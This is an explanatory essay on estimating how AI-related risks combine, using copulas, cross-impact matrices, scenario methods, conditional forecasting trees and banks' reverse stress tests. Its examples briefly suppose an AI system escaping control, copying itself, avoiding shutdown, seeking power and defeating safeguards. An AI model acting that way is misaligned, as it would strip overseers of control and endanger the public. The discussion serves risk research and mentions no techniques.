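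Comparing groups would not reveal how the worst months behave. Suppose researchers record the monthly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks and from failures of AI services for ten years, and find a correlation of 0.5. They would expect both to be in their worst 5% in about 1.5 months under the Gaussian copula, and in about 2.0 months under the t copula with four degrees of freedom. That difference is too small to detect by counting months, even though the t copula makes it five times as likely that both have a one-in-a-thousand month at the same time.

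Statisticians can estimate tail dependence better by fitting a copula to all the data instead of counting extreme cases. *Drivers of firm level tail dependence* (Conlon, Cotter and Ropotos, 2025) does this with daily stock returns for more than 33,000 companies, using a mixture of copulas with and without tail dependence. The method uses data from ordinary days to help estimate what happens on terrible ones, so it works only if the same pattern holds on both. That is doubtful for AI, because two safeguards might fail independently in everyday use but together against a system that is trying to defeat them.

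AI modellers also lack Li's starting point, because they have no market prices from which to infer the separate probability of each route to catastrophe. If those probabilities are wrong, refining the copula may do little good, as the example with 2% and 10% default risks suggests. And if a regulator approved AI systems using a published formula for how safeguards combine, developers would have a reason to look for the cheapest set that passed, much as banks looked for the riskiest pool that still earned a AAA rating.

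For a few yes-or-no events, it is better not to use a correlation. Suppose a modeller gives catastrophic misuse and catastrophic loss of control a 10% chance each, and joins them with a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5. The chance of both is then 3.2%, so loss of control has a 32% chance if the misuse catastrophe happens. An expert might accept 0.5 as a moderate figure but object to 32%, and could give reasons for preferring another number. Bank regulators avoid the correlation in their stress tests by specifying the joint disaster directly. To cover the five routes of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum with conditional probabilities, a modeller would need them for ten pairs and would have to make sure they were consistent with one another.

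## Cross-impact matrices, from 1968 to AI scenarios

Futures researchers have collected conditional probabilities of this kind since the 1960s, and they soon had trouble making experts' answers consistent with one another. Their main tool is the cross-impact matrix, a table showing how each event, if it occurs, changes the probability of every other.

The cross-impact method began as a game. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) recalls designing it with Olaf Helmer in the mid-1960s for Kaiser Aluminum, which gave away thousands of copies. Each card described a future event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to see whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the chances of other events.

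In 1968 Gordon and a colleague named Hayward turned the game into a computer program. Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, explains how it worked. The user gave each event a starting probability, then judged whether it would make each of the others more or less likely, how strongly and how soon. When one event happened, the program changed the probability P of another to a new value, which one can write as:

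P′ = P + s × P × (1 − P)

Here s lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the first event makes the second more likely, and close to zero if the effect is weak or has little time left to work. The program used random numbers to decide whether each event happened, one at a time, and adjusted the probabilities of the remaining events whenever one did. It repeated this 1,000 times, and the share of runs in which an event happened became its new probability. Gordon and Hayward tried this on the US decision to deploy Minuteman missiles and on the future of transport, making all the judgements themselves.

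Selwyn Enzer, an early critic, objected that the formula allows only small changes in the probability of unlikely events. The strongest possible influence raises a 20% chance to only 36%. Later versions multiply the odds instead, so an event that multiplies them by 20 raises a 20% chance to 83%.

### Three AI events

The made-up matrix below covers three events over ten years: a cyberattack that uses AI to disable vital services, an AI system escaping its developer's control, and a war between great powers. Each event's starting probability is its probability if neither of the other two happens.

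| If this happens | Starting probability | Cyberattack becomes | Escape becomes | War becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 20% | – | 25% | 10% |
| Escape | 10% | 40% | – | 10% |
| War | 5% | 60% | 20% | – |

Suppose the program picks war first and war happens. The chance of a cyberattack rises to 60%. If the cyberattack happens too, the program has to combine the effects of both events on the chance of escape. War multiplies the odds of escape by 2.25 and the cyberattack multiplies them by 3, which raises them from 1:9 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. With only three events, one can calculate the average over all six possible orders exactly instead of simulating it.

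| | Events independent | With the cross-impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 20% | 22% |
| Escape | 10% | 12% |
| War | 5% | 6% |
| At least one of the three | 31.6% | 31.6% |
| At least two | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The separate probabilities hardly change, and the chance of at least one event doesn't change at all, because an event can affect the others only after it has happened. But the chance of all three is nine times as high. An analyst who used the method only to adjust the separate probabilities, as Gordon and Hayward mainly did, would miss its most important result. To find out whether the events are worse together, the analyst would also need to estimate the harm from each combination, which the matrix does not include.

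### Answers that contradict each other

Many studies ask for starting probabilities of a different kind, in which the expert has already allowed for the other events. These are ordinary marginal probabilities, and they limit what the expert can consistently say next. If a cyberattack has a 20% chance and an escape has a 10% chance, both can happen at most 10% of the time. The chance of an escape given a cyberattack is therefore at most 10% divided by 20%, or 50%. An expert who answers 70% implies that both happen 14% of the time, which is more often than escapes happen at all. The general rule is:

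[P(A) + P(B) − 1] / P(A) ≤ P(B given A) ≤ P(B) / P(A)

If the expression on the left is negative, the lower limit is zero.

Answers can pass this test and still contradict each other, as in Gordon's example about the chemical industry. It gives a 25% chance that computers take over much of chemical research by 2000, and a 20% chance that returns on conventional research decline. If computers take over, the chance of declining returns falls to 5%. If returns decline, the chance that computers take over rises to 50%. All of these figures are within the limits, but the 5% figure implies a 1.25% chance that both events happen, while the 50% figure implies a 10% chance.

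Both answers are reasonable if they describe causes. Declining returns would push companies towards computers, and computers would then make declining returns less likely. The answers would then refer to different orders of events, so they need not give the same joint probability. But "If A happens, what is the new probability of B?" can be read as a question about what A would cause, or about what one should infer on learning that A has happened at some point. Mitchell and Tydeman, two later developers of the method, reported that such questions often confused participants, who tended to assume that A came first.

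The simulation processes events in random order, which causes another problem. When Gordon makes the computer takeover certain and reruns the matrix, the chance of declining returns falls from 20% to 13%, although the matrix sets it at 5%. This is probably because in about half the runs the program determines whether returns decline before it gets to computers, too early for the takeover to affect the result. A government that used such a model to estimate how a war would change the risk of losing control of AI could get an effect about half as large as its experts intended.

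### How later versions correct the answers

Enzer's solution was a boundary rule, which assumes that the expert was right about the direction of an influence but wrong about its size. In the example above, a 70% chance of escape after a cyberattack implies a −5% chance of escape without one. The rule raises the −5% to zero and recalculates, which lowers the 70% to 50%. This is the smallest change that works, but it commits the expert to the view that an AI system can escape only if there is a cyberattack. The expert may instead believe that the chance of escape is 70% with a cyberattack and 5% without one, in which case the original 10% estimate of the overall chance of escape should be 18%.

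Other developers left more of the correction to the experts. Murray Turoff showed experts what their answers implied and let them revise until they were satisfied. Rakesh Sarin proposed a program that would calculate the permitted range for each new answer before the expert gave it. Mitchell and Tydeman asked separately how likely B is when A comes first and how likely A is when B comes first, then calculated the ordinary conditional probabilities from the replies.

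SMIC-74, a French method by Duperrin and Godet, starts from complete combinations of events. Three events have eight combinations, from none happening to all three. The program assigns the eight combinations probabilities that add up to 100% and come as close as possible to the experts' answers. The result is always coherent, but Mitchell and Tydeman pointed out that many different sets of probabilities may fit equally well. The number of combinations also doubles with each added event, so 20 events have more than a million combinations.

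For AI, going back to the expert seems better than any automatic rule, because silently repairing the numbers hides the reason they contradict each other. Often the expert pictured a world without the other event when giving the first answer. The same mistake makes published AI estimates so hard to combine.

### Scores in place of probabilities

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balance analysis, introduced in 2006, avoids these contradictions by not asking for probabilities. Experts choose a set of factors, give each one a few possible states, and score how strongly each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of another, typically from −3 to +3. A scenario picks one state for every factor. The support for a state l is then:

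score of l = Σ C(zᵢ → l)

The sum runs over all the other factors, zᵢ is the state of factor i in the scenario, and C is its influence on l. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state, with ties allowed.

A made-up example has three factors with two states each. Great powers either cooperate on AI or race, regulation is strong or weak, and serious AI incidents are rare or frequent.

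| This state | Favours this one | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Weak regulation | 2 |
| Race | Frequent incidents | 1 |
| Weak regulation | Race | 1 |
| Weak regulation | Frequent incidents | 2 |
| Frequent incidents | Race | 1 |
| Frequent incidents | Strong regulation | 1 |

A score for one state counts equally against its alternative, and opposite states have opposite effects, so cooperation gives strong regulation 2 points. Two of the eight scenarios are consistent. In one, the powers cooperate, regulation is strong and incidents are rare. In the other, they race, regulation is weak and incidents are frequent. There, weak regulation gets 2 points from the race and loses 1 because incidents alarm the public, for a total of 1, while strong regulation gets −1.

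Now suppose that frequent incidents favour strong regulation by 3 instead of 1, while rare incidents still favour weak regulation by 1. The bad scenario is then no longer consistent, which leaves only the good one. Whether a world of racing and accidents can last therefore depends on how strongly governments react to accidents, as it did in the discussion of Bales's argument. But the analysis doesn't give a probability for either scenario, and nobody has measured governments' reaction on the scale from −3 to +3.

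In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) applied the method to Germany's energy transition up to 2050. They replaced the human experts with a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which played five specialists who argued before agreeing on each score. The panel settled on 15 factors with three states each, which gives more than 14 million possible scenarios and requires 1,890 scores.

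The panel also gave a confidence level for each score. The program then simulated many paths in five-year steps, drawing each score at random around the panel's figure, with more variation for scores it was less confident in. A second simulated panel, representing stakeholders, chose a preferred path from the results, and another panel turned that path into inputs for energy models.

The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, so a critic can look up the reasoning behind any score. However, all five specialists were the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right. Ross and Ross also acknowledge that a consistent scenario may not make a coherent story, and that the method looks for states in which a system settles and does not explicitly model abrupt breaks from one regime to another. This seriously limits its use for studying catastrophes, many of which would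 be such breaks.

### AI scenarios built from ratings of single conditions

The most detailed attempt to do something similar for AI risk used morphological analysis. This method lists the dimensions of a problem and the possible conditions of each, then removes combinations that can't occur. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14 dimensions, such as the speed of AI progress, the degree of international competition and the state of governance. They counted 47 conditions across these dimensions, which can combine in about 15 million ways.

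They sought answers from AI researchers, safety teams at companies, risk analysts in defence and intelligence, and members of online AI alignment forums. They received 79 surveys rating how likely each condition was and 42 rating its impact on security and stability. On a scale from 0 to 1, the conditions rated highest for impact were a very fast takeoff in AI abilities (0.88), an arms race (0.86) and AI systems that seek influence (0.84).

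Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each condition independently, not to say how one would affect another. They then calculated a value for every pair by averaging the two ratings. A fast takeoff during an arms race therefore gets an impact of 0.87, slightly less than a fast takeoff alone. No pair can score worse than the worse of its two conditions, so the calculation rules out superadditive harm from the start.

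The likelihood ratings have a similar problem. A fast takeoff scores 0.45 and an arms race 0.67, and the pair scores their average, 0.56. This makes the pair more likely than a fast takeoff alone, which is impossible if the ratings are probabilities. They can't be probabilities anyway, because the ratings for advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years and in over 40 years add up to 1.51 instead of 1.

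Kilian and colleagues also report strong correlations between the ratings, such as −0.9 between governance and the innovations that might speed up AI, and treat them as signs of interdependence. But these correlations show which items people scored alike or differently, not that better governance would slow innovation.

After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, they sorted the remaining 1,120 by score into four groups and wrote a scenario for each. In *Balancing Act*, countries turn inward and AI stays weak until after about 2062. In *Accelerating Change*, competing blocs develop AI faster than institutions can adapt. In *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, many limited systems become hard to control as they interact. In *Emergence*, a secretive programme outside the West makes a sudden leap before 2042, during an arms race. They rate *Emergence* as the least likely scenario and the most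 dangerous. The four scenarios are varied and plausible, but grouping by similar scores gives little reason to think that the conditions in each would occur together.

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) also used morphological analysis, along with expert consultation, to write five scenarios. One has an ending in which a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available model, and hackers then use uncensored versions of it. Automated attacks and disinformation spread at the same time, and rising tension between governments makes it harder for them to respond together. This is close to Bales's polycrisis, and the order of events makes it easy to see where a government could step in. But a story doesn't show how strong each link is, so a reader can't tell which step would be worth the most money to prevent.

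### The number of judgements and what they are worth

A cross-impact matrix for n events needs n² − n conditional judgements. Ten events need 90 and forty need 1,560, and Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high." The 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues asked about would need 552. Tired experts are unlikely to answer the last questions as well as the first.

Even a full matrix leaves out effects that depend on three events at once. In the AI example, the 43% chance of escape after both a war and a cyberattack came from multiplying odds rather than from an expert. Suppose the two together would overwhelm the people guarding AI systems, and the true figure is 90%. Using 90% whenever escape is the last event decided raises the chance of all three from 0.9% to 1.3%. Asking experts about every such case would be exhausting, since 24 risks would require another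 6,072 judgements.

It is also unclear how reliable the judgements are. Gordon says no one has proved that people estimate conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones. Once a guess is in a matrix, a computer can process it thousands of times and report the result to a decimal place, which readers may mistake for a measurement.

Defenders of these methods reply that the purpose is to expose assumptions. Gordon says one of the main benefits of the matrix is what people learn while filling it in, especially when a contradiction makes them reconsider. He also recommends changing one uncertain judgement at a time and rerunning the model to find out which judgements deserve more work. *AI Alternative Futures*, the post that invited people to take the survey behind the four AI scenarios, says that scenario modelling "is not about prediction". Its author admitted in a reply that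 the survey was "rather ambiguous".

The defence works for a matrix that people actually filled in, because each cell is a claim that someone can dispute. It is weaker for the AI survey, where averaging replaced the assumptions that most needed exposing. It also doesn't justify using the output as a forecast. A small matrix with clearly defined events would keep most of the benefit for a reasonable amount of work. The five routes of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would need only 20 conditional judgements, few enough to put to trained forecasters and discuss one by one.

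## Asking forecasters conditional questions about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute began asking forecasters conditional questions about AI in 2022. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's first such study. A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network in which each event changes the probability of those below it, with the outcome of most interest at the bottom.

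The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with detailed rules for deciding what had happened.

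Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these answers to choose a shorter list, and the same eight forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question in it. Eleven experts each answered a few of the questions on the shorter list, so most questions had only four to six expert answers.

### Value of information

An event is worth asking about if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's mind. Value of information combines the two. If U is extinction and c is the event in the question, then:

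VOI = P(c) × D[P(U given c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U given not c), P(U)]

D[p, q] = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

D measures how far a new probability p is from the old probability q. McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by the highest possible value for that forecaster, which is the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. A score of 5% means the answer would remove, on average, 5% of the forecaster's uncertainty.

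One superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1%. They gave only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or jobs by 2030, but would raise their extinction estimate to 10% if that happened. The value of information is then 0.0020 out of a maximum of 0.0079, which gives a score of 25%.

These are the five questions that the superforecasters found most informative, followed by the two that the experts did.

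| Event | Probability (superforecasters) | Score (superforecasters) | Score (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 6% | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of accounts, elections or jobs by 2030 | 16% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
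| Developers shut down a costly AI system that seeks power by 2050 | 38% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts say by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will become cheap to make | 39% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 38% | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no highly capable AI system shows good signs of being aligned | 34% | 0.4% | 14.7% |

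Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the trees scored nine times as high on average as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms (p = .025). Among those resolving after 2030, the tree questions scored eleven times as high, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

The comparison favours the tree questions because the researchers chose most of them partly because the quick answers suggested they were informative, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. A similar filter might have found better questions on the platforms too.

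### What eight forecasters can show

The study is reasonable evidence that interviews can produce questions forecasters consider informative. It can't show which question is best, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The question about people losing access to accounts and elections came second among superforecasters because one of the eight scored it at 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that answer, the ninefold advantage would also fall to about sixfold.

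The panel's averages are hard to reuse in a model. On average, the superforecasters gave the disaster with a million deaths a 6% chance and said it would multiply their estimate of the chance of extinction by 23. No single person could consistently hold both views, because an event with a 6% chance can multiply another probability by at most about 17.

The answers were also unstable. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction was 0.25% in July 2023. The average among the seven who answered a further survey in early 2024 was 0.94%. Five had not changed their estimates, one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4%, and one had gone from 1% to 4.2%. An interaction of a few tenths of a percentage point would be impossible to distinguish from one person's change of mind.

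### Two groups that disagreed about AI

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks, the eleven participants who were worried about AI worked a median of 31 hours, and the eleven sceptics a median of 80. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

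The two groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

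Several answers together might close more of the gap, but we can't tell from the study how much. The Institute says it doesn't know how strongly the events are correlated, or how people would update if several happened. Two findings might be nearly redundant, or each might matter only if the other was also true.

### Most studies condition on one event at a time

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, because a government that learns some event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether its actions would change that chance. Several recent studies do this, usually with a single condition.

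The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The 8-point difference includes whatever interactions the experts thought of, but doesn't show how much any of them contributes. Some experts argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine.

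*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) also asks for forecasts conditional on rapid progress. It finds that experts disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. An unconditional forecast would not have separated these two disagreements. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction given each of four events from the original study, but again only one event at a time.

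Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, come closer to measuring an interaction. They asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With both stricter protection of AI models against misuse and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%. The 1.25% figure is therefore the risk with neither safeguard, and the 0.4% figure is the risk with both. The reductions from each safeguard alone add up to the combined reduction only if the risks with each one alone total 1.65%.

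The original study includes an exception, in its early 2024 survey, where McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events. The forecasters' average estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.94%. It rose to 6.2% if experts judged extinction-level pathogens feasible and AI also killed over a million people without an effective response, and roughly halved if neither happened. These two events are superadditive if the extinction risks given each one alone add up to less than about 6.7%. The researchers used the answers to draw a tree and did not calculate a contrast, but others can calculate one from the published data.

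Some of the tree questions already combine conditions. The top one requires both a million deaths and an ineffective response. Its high score doesn't show how much of the danger comes from the deaths, from the response, and from the two together. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the value of two conditions together could be "additive, synergistic, or antagonistic".

### A set of four forecasts

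The interaction contrast requires the risk with both events, with each alone, and with neither. An invented set of questions could use these definitions:

- **Attacks.** Between 2027 and 2030, cyberattacks by AI systems cut off power, water or hospital care for at least a million people for three days or more, on at least three occasions.
- **Escape.** In the same period, a developer or a national government confirms that an AI system ran copies of itself for at least 30 days on computers its developer did not control.
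- **Catastrophe.** Between 2031 and 2035, AI systems cause at least a million deaths within 12 months, and no human intended those deaths.

A panel of five people, chosen in advance, decides by majority vote whether each event happened. The catastrophe period starts after the attack period ends, so deaths in the attacks can't count as part of the catastrophe. Forecasters also know the order of events, which often causes confusion in cross-impact studies.

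Forecasters then estimate the chance of each combination of attacks and escape, and the chance of a catastrophe given each one. The answers below are invented.

| Situation at the end of 2030 | Chance of this situation | Catastrophe: first forecaster | Catastrophe: second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Attacks only | 12% | 0.50% | 0.99% |
| Escape only | 9% | 1.00% | 1.66% |
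| Both | 4% | 4.00% | 2.53% |

The interaction contrast is 4.00 − 0.50 − 1.00 + 0.20, or 2.7 percentage points, for the first forecaster and zero for the second. Yet the two would give the same answer to every question with a single condition, so researchers could not discover the disagreement by asking only such questions. Both forecasters put the risk at about 1.4% if the attacks happen, 1.9% if an escape happens, and 0.46% overall.

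Researchers should calculate each forecaster's contrast before summarising the results. The mean of the contrasts equals the contrast of the mean answers, but the same isn't true of medians, which the Institute often reports.

### Evidence of danger or a cause of it

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on prediction markets, points out that a conditional probability describes what to expect if you observe an event, which may differ from what would happen if you caused it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an invented example in which a third factor, whether Kim Jong-un is still in power, links Hillary Clinton's election to a nuclear attack on the United States. A market would show a higher risk of attack if she won, even though electing her wouldn't cause the increase.

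The same problem affects warning shots, meaning alarming but limited AI incidents. In a comment on the forum post announcing *Conditional Trees*, Will Aldred asked why the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot as without one. An incident suggests that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. Suppose that it halves the risk of catastrophe however hard AI is to control:

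| | AI is easy to control (80% likely) | AI is hard to control (20% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning shot | 5% | 50% |
| Catastrophe without a warning shot | 1% | 20% |
| Catastrophe with a warning shot | 0.5% | 10% |

A forecaster who believed all this should put the risk at 7.3% after a warning shot and 3.2% without one, because a warning shot probably means that AI is hard to control. A government that took the figures as causal would conclude that the warning shot more than doubled the risk, when it actually halved it.

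Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that few experts had answered the question and that those who did may have thought this particular kind of incident would not provoke a useful response. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group said they would lower their estimates after a series of increasingly deadly incidents, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

An interaction can also come entirely from evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and if it isn't, there is no risk. Two kinds of incident each have a 50% chance of happening if AI is hard to control and a 5% chance if it isn't, and neither causes anything. The risk is then about 0.1% if neither happens, 1% if only one does, and 10% if both do. The contrast is about 8 percentage points, but preventing the incidents would not make a catastrophe less likely.

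One remedy is to ask the four questions twice, once assuming that AI is hard to control and once assuming that it is easy, which would make both contrasts zero in this example. But this doubles the work and covers only the hidden conditions that researchers think of. Another remedy is to assign the condition at random. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial that randomly gave some of 153 novices access to language models for laboratory work. About 5% of those given access completed the three main tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. Trials cannot randomise wars or escapes, but they can estimate individual steps on the way to a catastrophe.

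Some conditions, such as a new law, depend on someone's decision. For these, *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides on using prediction markets to advise decisions, suggests letting insiders trade and making clear when the decision will be made. Otherwise the decision may reveal information that the forecasters lacked, and their conditional estimates will reflect that information as well as the decision's effects.

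### Conjunctions and unpacking

People often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In a 1982 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a probability more than three times as high as those asked about a break alone.

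McCaslin and colleagues found that their forecasters often began by implying that the probability of both extinction and the event in the question was higher than the probability of extinction. The same contradiction arises in cross-impact matrices.

A related bias appears when researchers split an event into parts. Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people gave death from natural causes a 58% probability, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. Something similar may have happened in the survey of 16 combinations. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two large increases in extinction estimates might have come from either recent events or thinking through scenarios.

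The two biases affect the interaction contrast differently. If thinking in detail adds the same amount to all four answers, the contrast doesn't change, because the additions cancel. But if a story that combines attacks with an escape seems especially plausible, only the answer for that combination rises. Raising it from 4% to 6% in the first forecaster's answers would raise the contrast from 2.7 to 4.7 points.

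The usual remedy is to check for contradictions. In the main survey, the software prompted forecasters to revise inconsistent answers, and the researchers followed up if any remained. For the 16 combinations, they made sure that each person's probabilities added up to 100% and showed the overall risk those answers implied. These checks make the numbers consistent, but a forecaster can remove a contradiction by raising the overall estimate when the mistake was in the conditional one. Researchers could measure the bias by asking one random group for the overall risk and another for the four parts, then comparing the totals.

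### The number of questions

A forecaster has to give both a probability and a conditional risk for each of the 16 combinations of four events, which makes 32 answers. The five routes of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would require 64 answers, which would take each forecaster more than 21 hours at 20 minutes an answer.

McCaslin and colleagues found that experts were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions, so they gave the 16 combinations only to superforecasters. They chose the four events by how informative each was on its own. This method keeps the work manageable, but it can leave out an event that matters only alongside another. If an escape were harmless unless the power was already off, and power cuts were rare, a question about escape alone would score close to zero.

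Language models could answer more questions than people can. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls it promising that models role-playing as experts have given risk estimates that correlate highly with those of human experts. It also warns that such estimates reflect the models' training and may be biased. A high correlation across separate risks would not show that a model estimates the risk of combinations well, because the contrast depends on small differences between answers.

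### Conditions that never occur

Only one of the four situations will exist at the end of 2030, so at most one of each forecaster's four conditional estimates can be scored. The estimate for both events matters most, and in the invented example there is a 96% chance that nobody can score it. Even if both events did happen, a single outcome would be little evidence of whether 4% or 2.5% had been the better estimate. McCaslin and colleagues say they don't know whether people make accurate conditional forecasts.

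Researchers can at least check whether people change their minds as they said they would. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how different results would change their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models to succeed. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning that only 5% had succeeded, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most of those who changed their estimate lowered it, as expected, but Parry and colleagues don't report whether they changed it by as much as they had predicted.

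In the earlier study of biological risk, the median expert said that the annual risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a particular test. The Institute found that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. Yet the median estimate in Parry and colleagues' first survey, later that year, was still 0.3%. This is weak evidence that a conditional forecast may not predict what people will believe once the condition is met, because the panels and question wording differed and some forecasters may not have known about the result.

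Forecasters would do better to practise on events that happen often. The Institute has run a conditional trees experiment on baseball games, whose results arrive within hours. For AI, forecasters could estimate how often hospitals will have to cancel operations next year, depending on whether they suffer a cyberattack and whether they have replaced their scheduling staff with AI. With several thousand hospitals, all four combinations would probably occur, and researchers could compare the forecast contrast with the real one.

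## Reverse stress tests in banking and insurance

Someone has to choose a combination of risks before forecasters can estimate its risk. Banks and insurers look for dangerous combinations by assuming that they have collapsed and working backwards to what could have caused it.

An ordinary stress test starts with a scenario, such as a deep recession, and computes what the firm would lose. A reverse stress test starts with the firm's failure and looks for scenarios that could cause it. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) draws the two as opposite arrows between scenario and loss. The fault trees used for reactors also work backwards from a failure, but their parts either work or don't, whereas a bank's losses depend on how far defaults, prices and interest rates move.

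### UK rules after the 2008 crisis

In 2009, after the credit crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, said banks should look for scenarios that could threaten their survival. The committee expected this search to "uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks" (quoted in Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, 2026).

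The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) made reverse stress tests compulsory. Hamilton (2010) reports that firms had 12 months to comply, and the PRA rulebook dates the rule to December 14, 2010. Paul Sharma, an FSA director quoted in MPA's *FSA strengthens stress testing*, said it was "essential that firms identify what could cause their business to fail".

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, has since taken over the rule. Under the PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing*, a bank must identify a range of circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk of failure is unacceptably high, the bank must act to reduce it. It must also document the test, and its senior management or governing body must approve the results at least once a year.

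In its guidance *Reverse stress testing*, the PRA defines failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer do business, which may happen well before its money runs out. The guidance says a firm could consider the collapse of a major trading partner and a wider market disruption, "whether or not combined". Since this is only a suggestion, a bank may be able to comply with scenarios that each have one cause.

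The Bank of England also expects insurers to run reverse tests when they assess their own risks and solvency. The idea spread more slowly in the European Union. According to the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on institutions stress testing* (2018), only a few national supervisors had required reverse tests by then, and stress test scenarios were still not severe enough.

### The most plausible way to fail

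Any bank would fail if all its borrowers defaulted on the same day, so a reverse test needs some way to rule out scenarios that are too far-fetched. *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) uses a common definition, which picks the most likely scenario among those whose loss passes a threshold:

s* = the s that maximises f(s), subject to L(s) ≥ ℓ

Here s is a list of shocks, f(s) is their joint probability density, L(s) is the resulting loss, and ℓ is the loss that would break the firm. Hurlin and colleagues call s* the design point, a structural engineering term for the most probable point at which a structure fails.

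If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the most likely failing scenario is the one closest to ordinary conditions. The measure of closeness is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a scenario as closer if its shocks tend to occur together. For two shocks x and y, measured in standard deviations and with correlation ρ, its square is:

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a bank with £8 billion of capital faces two independent shocks, a rise in loan defaults (x) and a rise in withdrawals by depositors (y). Each costs £1 billion per standard deviation. But to repay depositors the bank has to sell loans, and buyers pay less for them when more borrowers are defaulting. This adds a loss of xy, so the total loss in billions of pounds is x + y + xy, counting any improvement as zero.

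| Rise in defaults | Rise in withdrawals | Loss | Outcome | Likelihood relative to the third row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | £4bn | Survives | 2% |
| 0 | 4 | £4bn | Survives | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | £8bn | Fails | 100% |
| 3 | 1.25 | £8bn | Fails | 28% |

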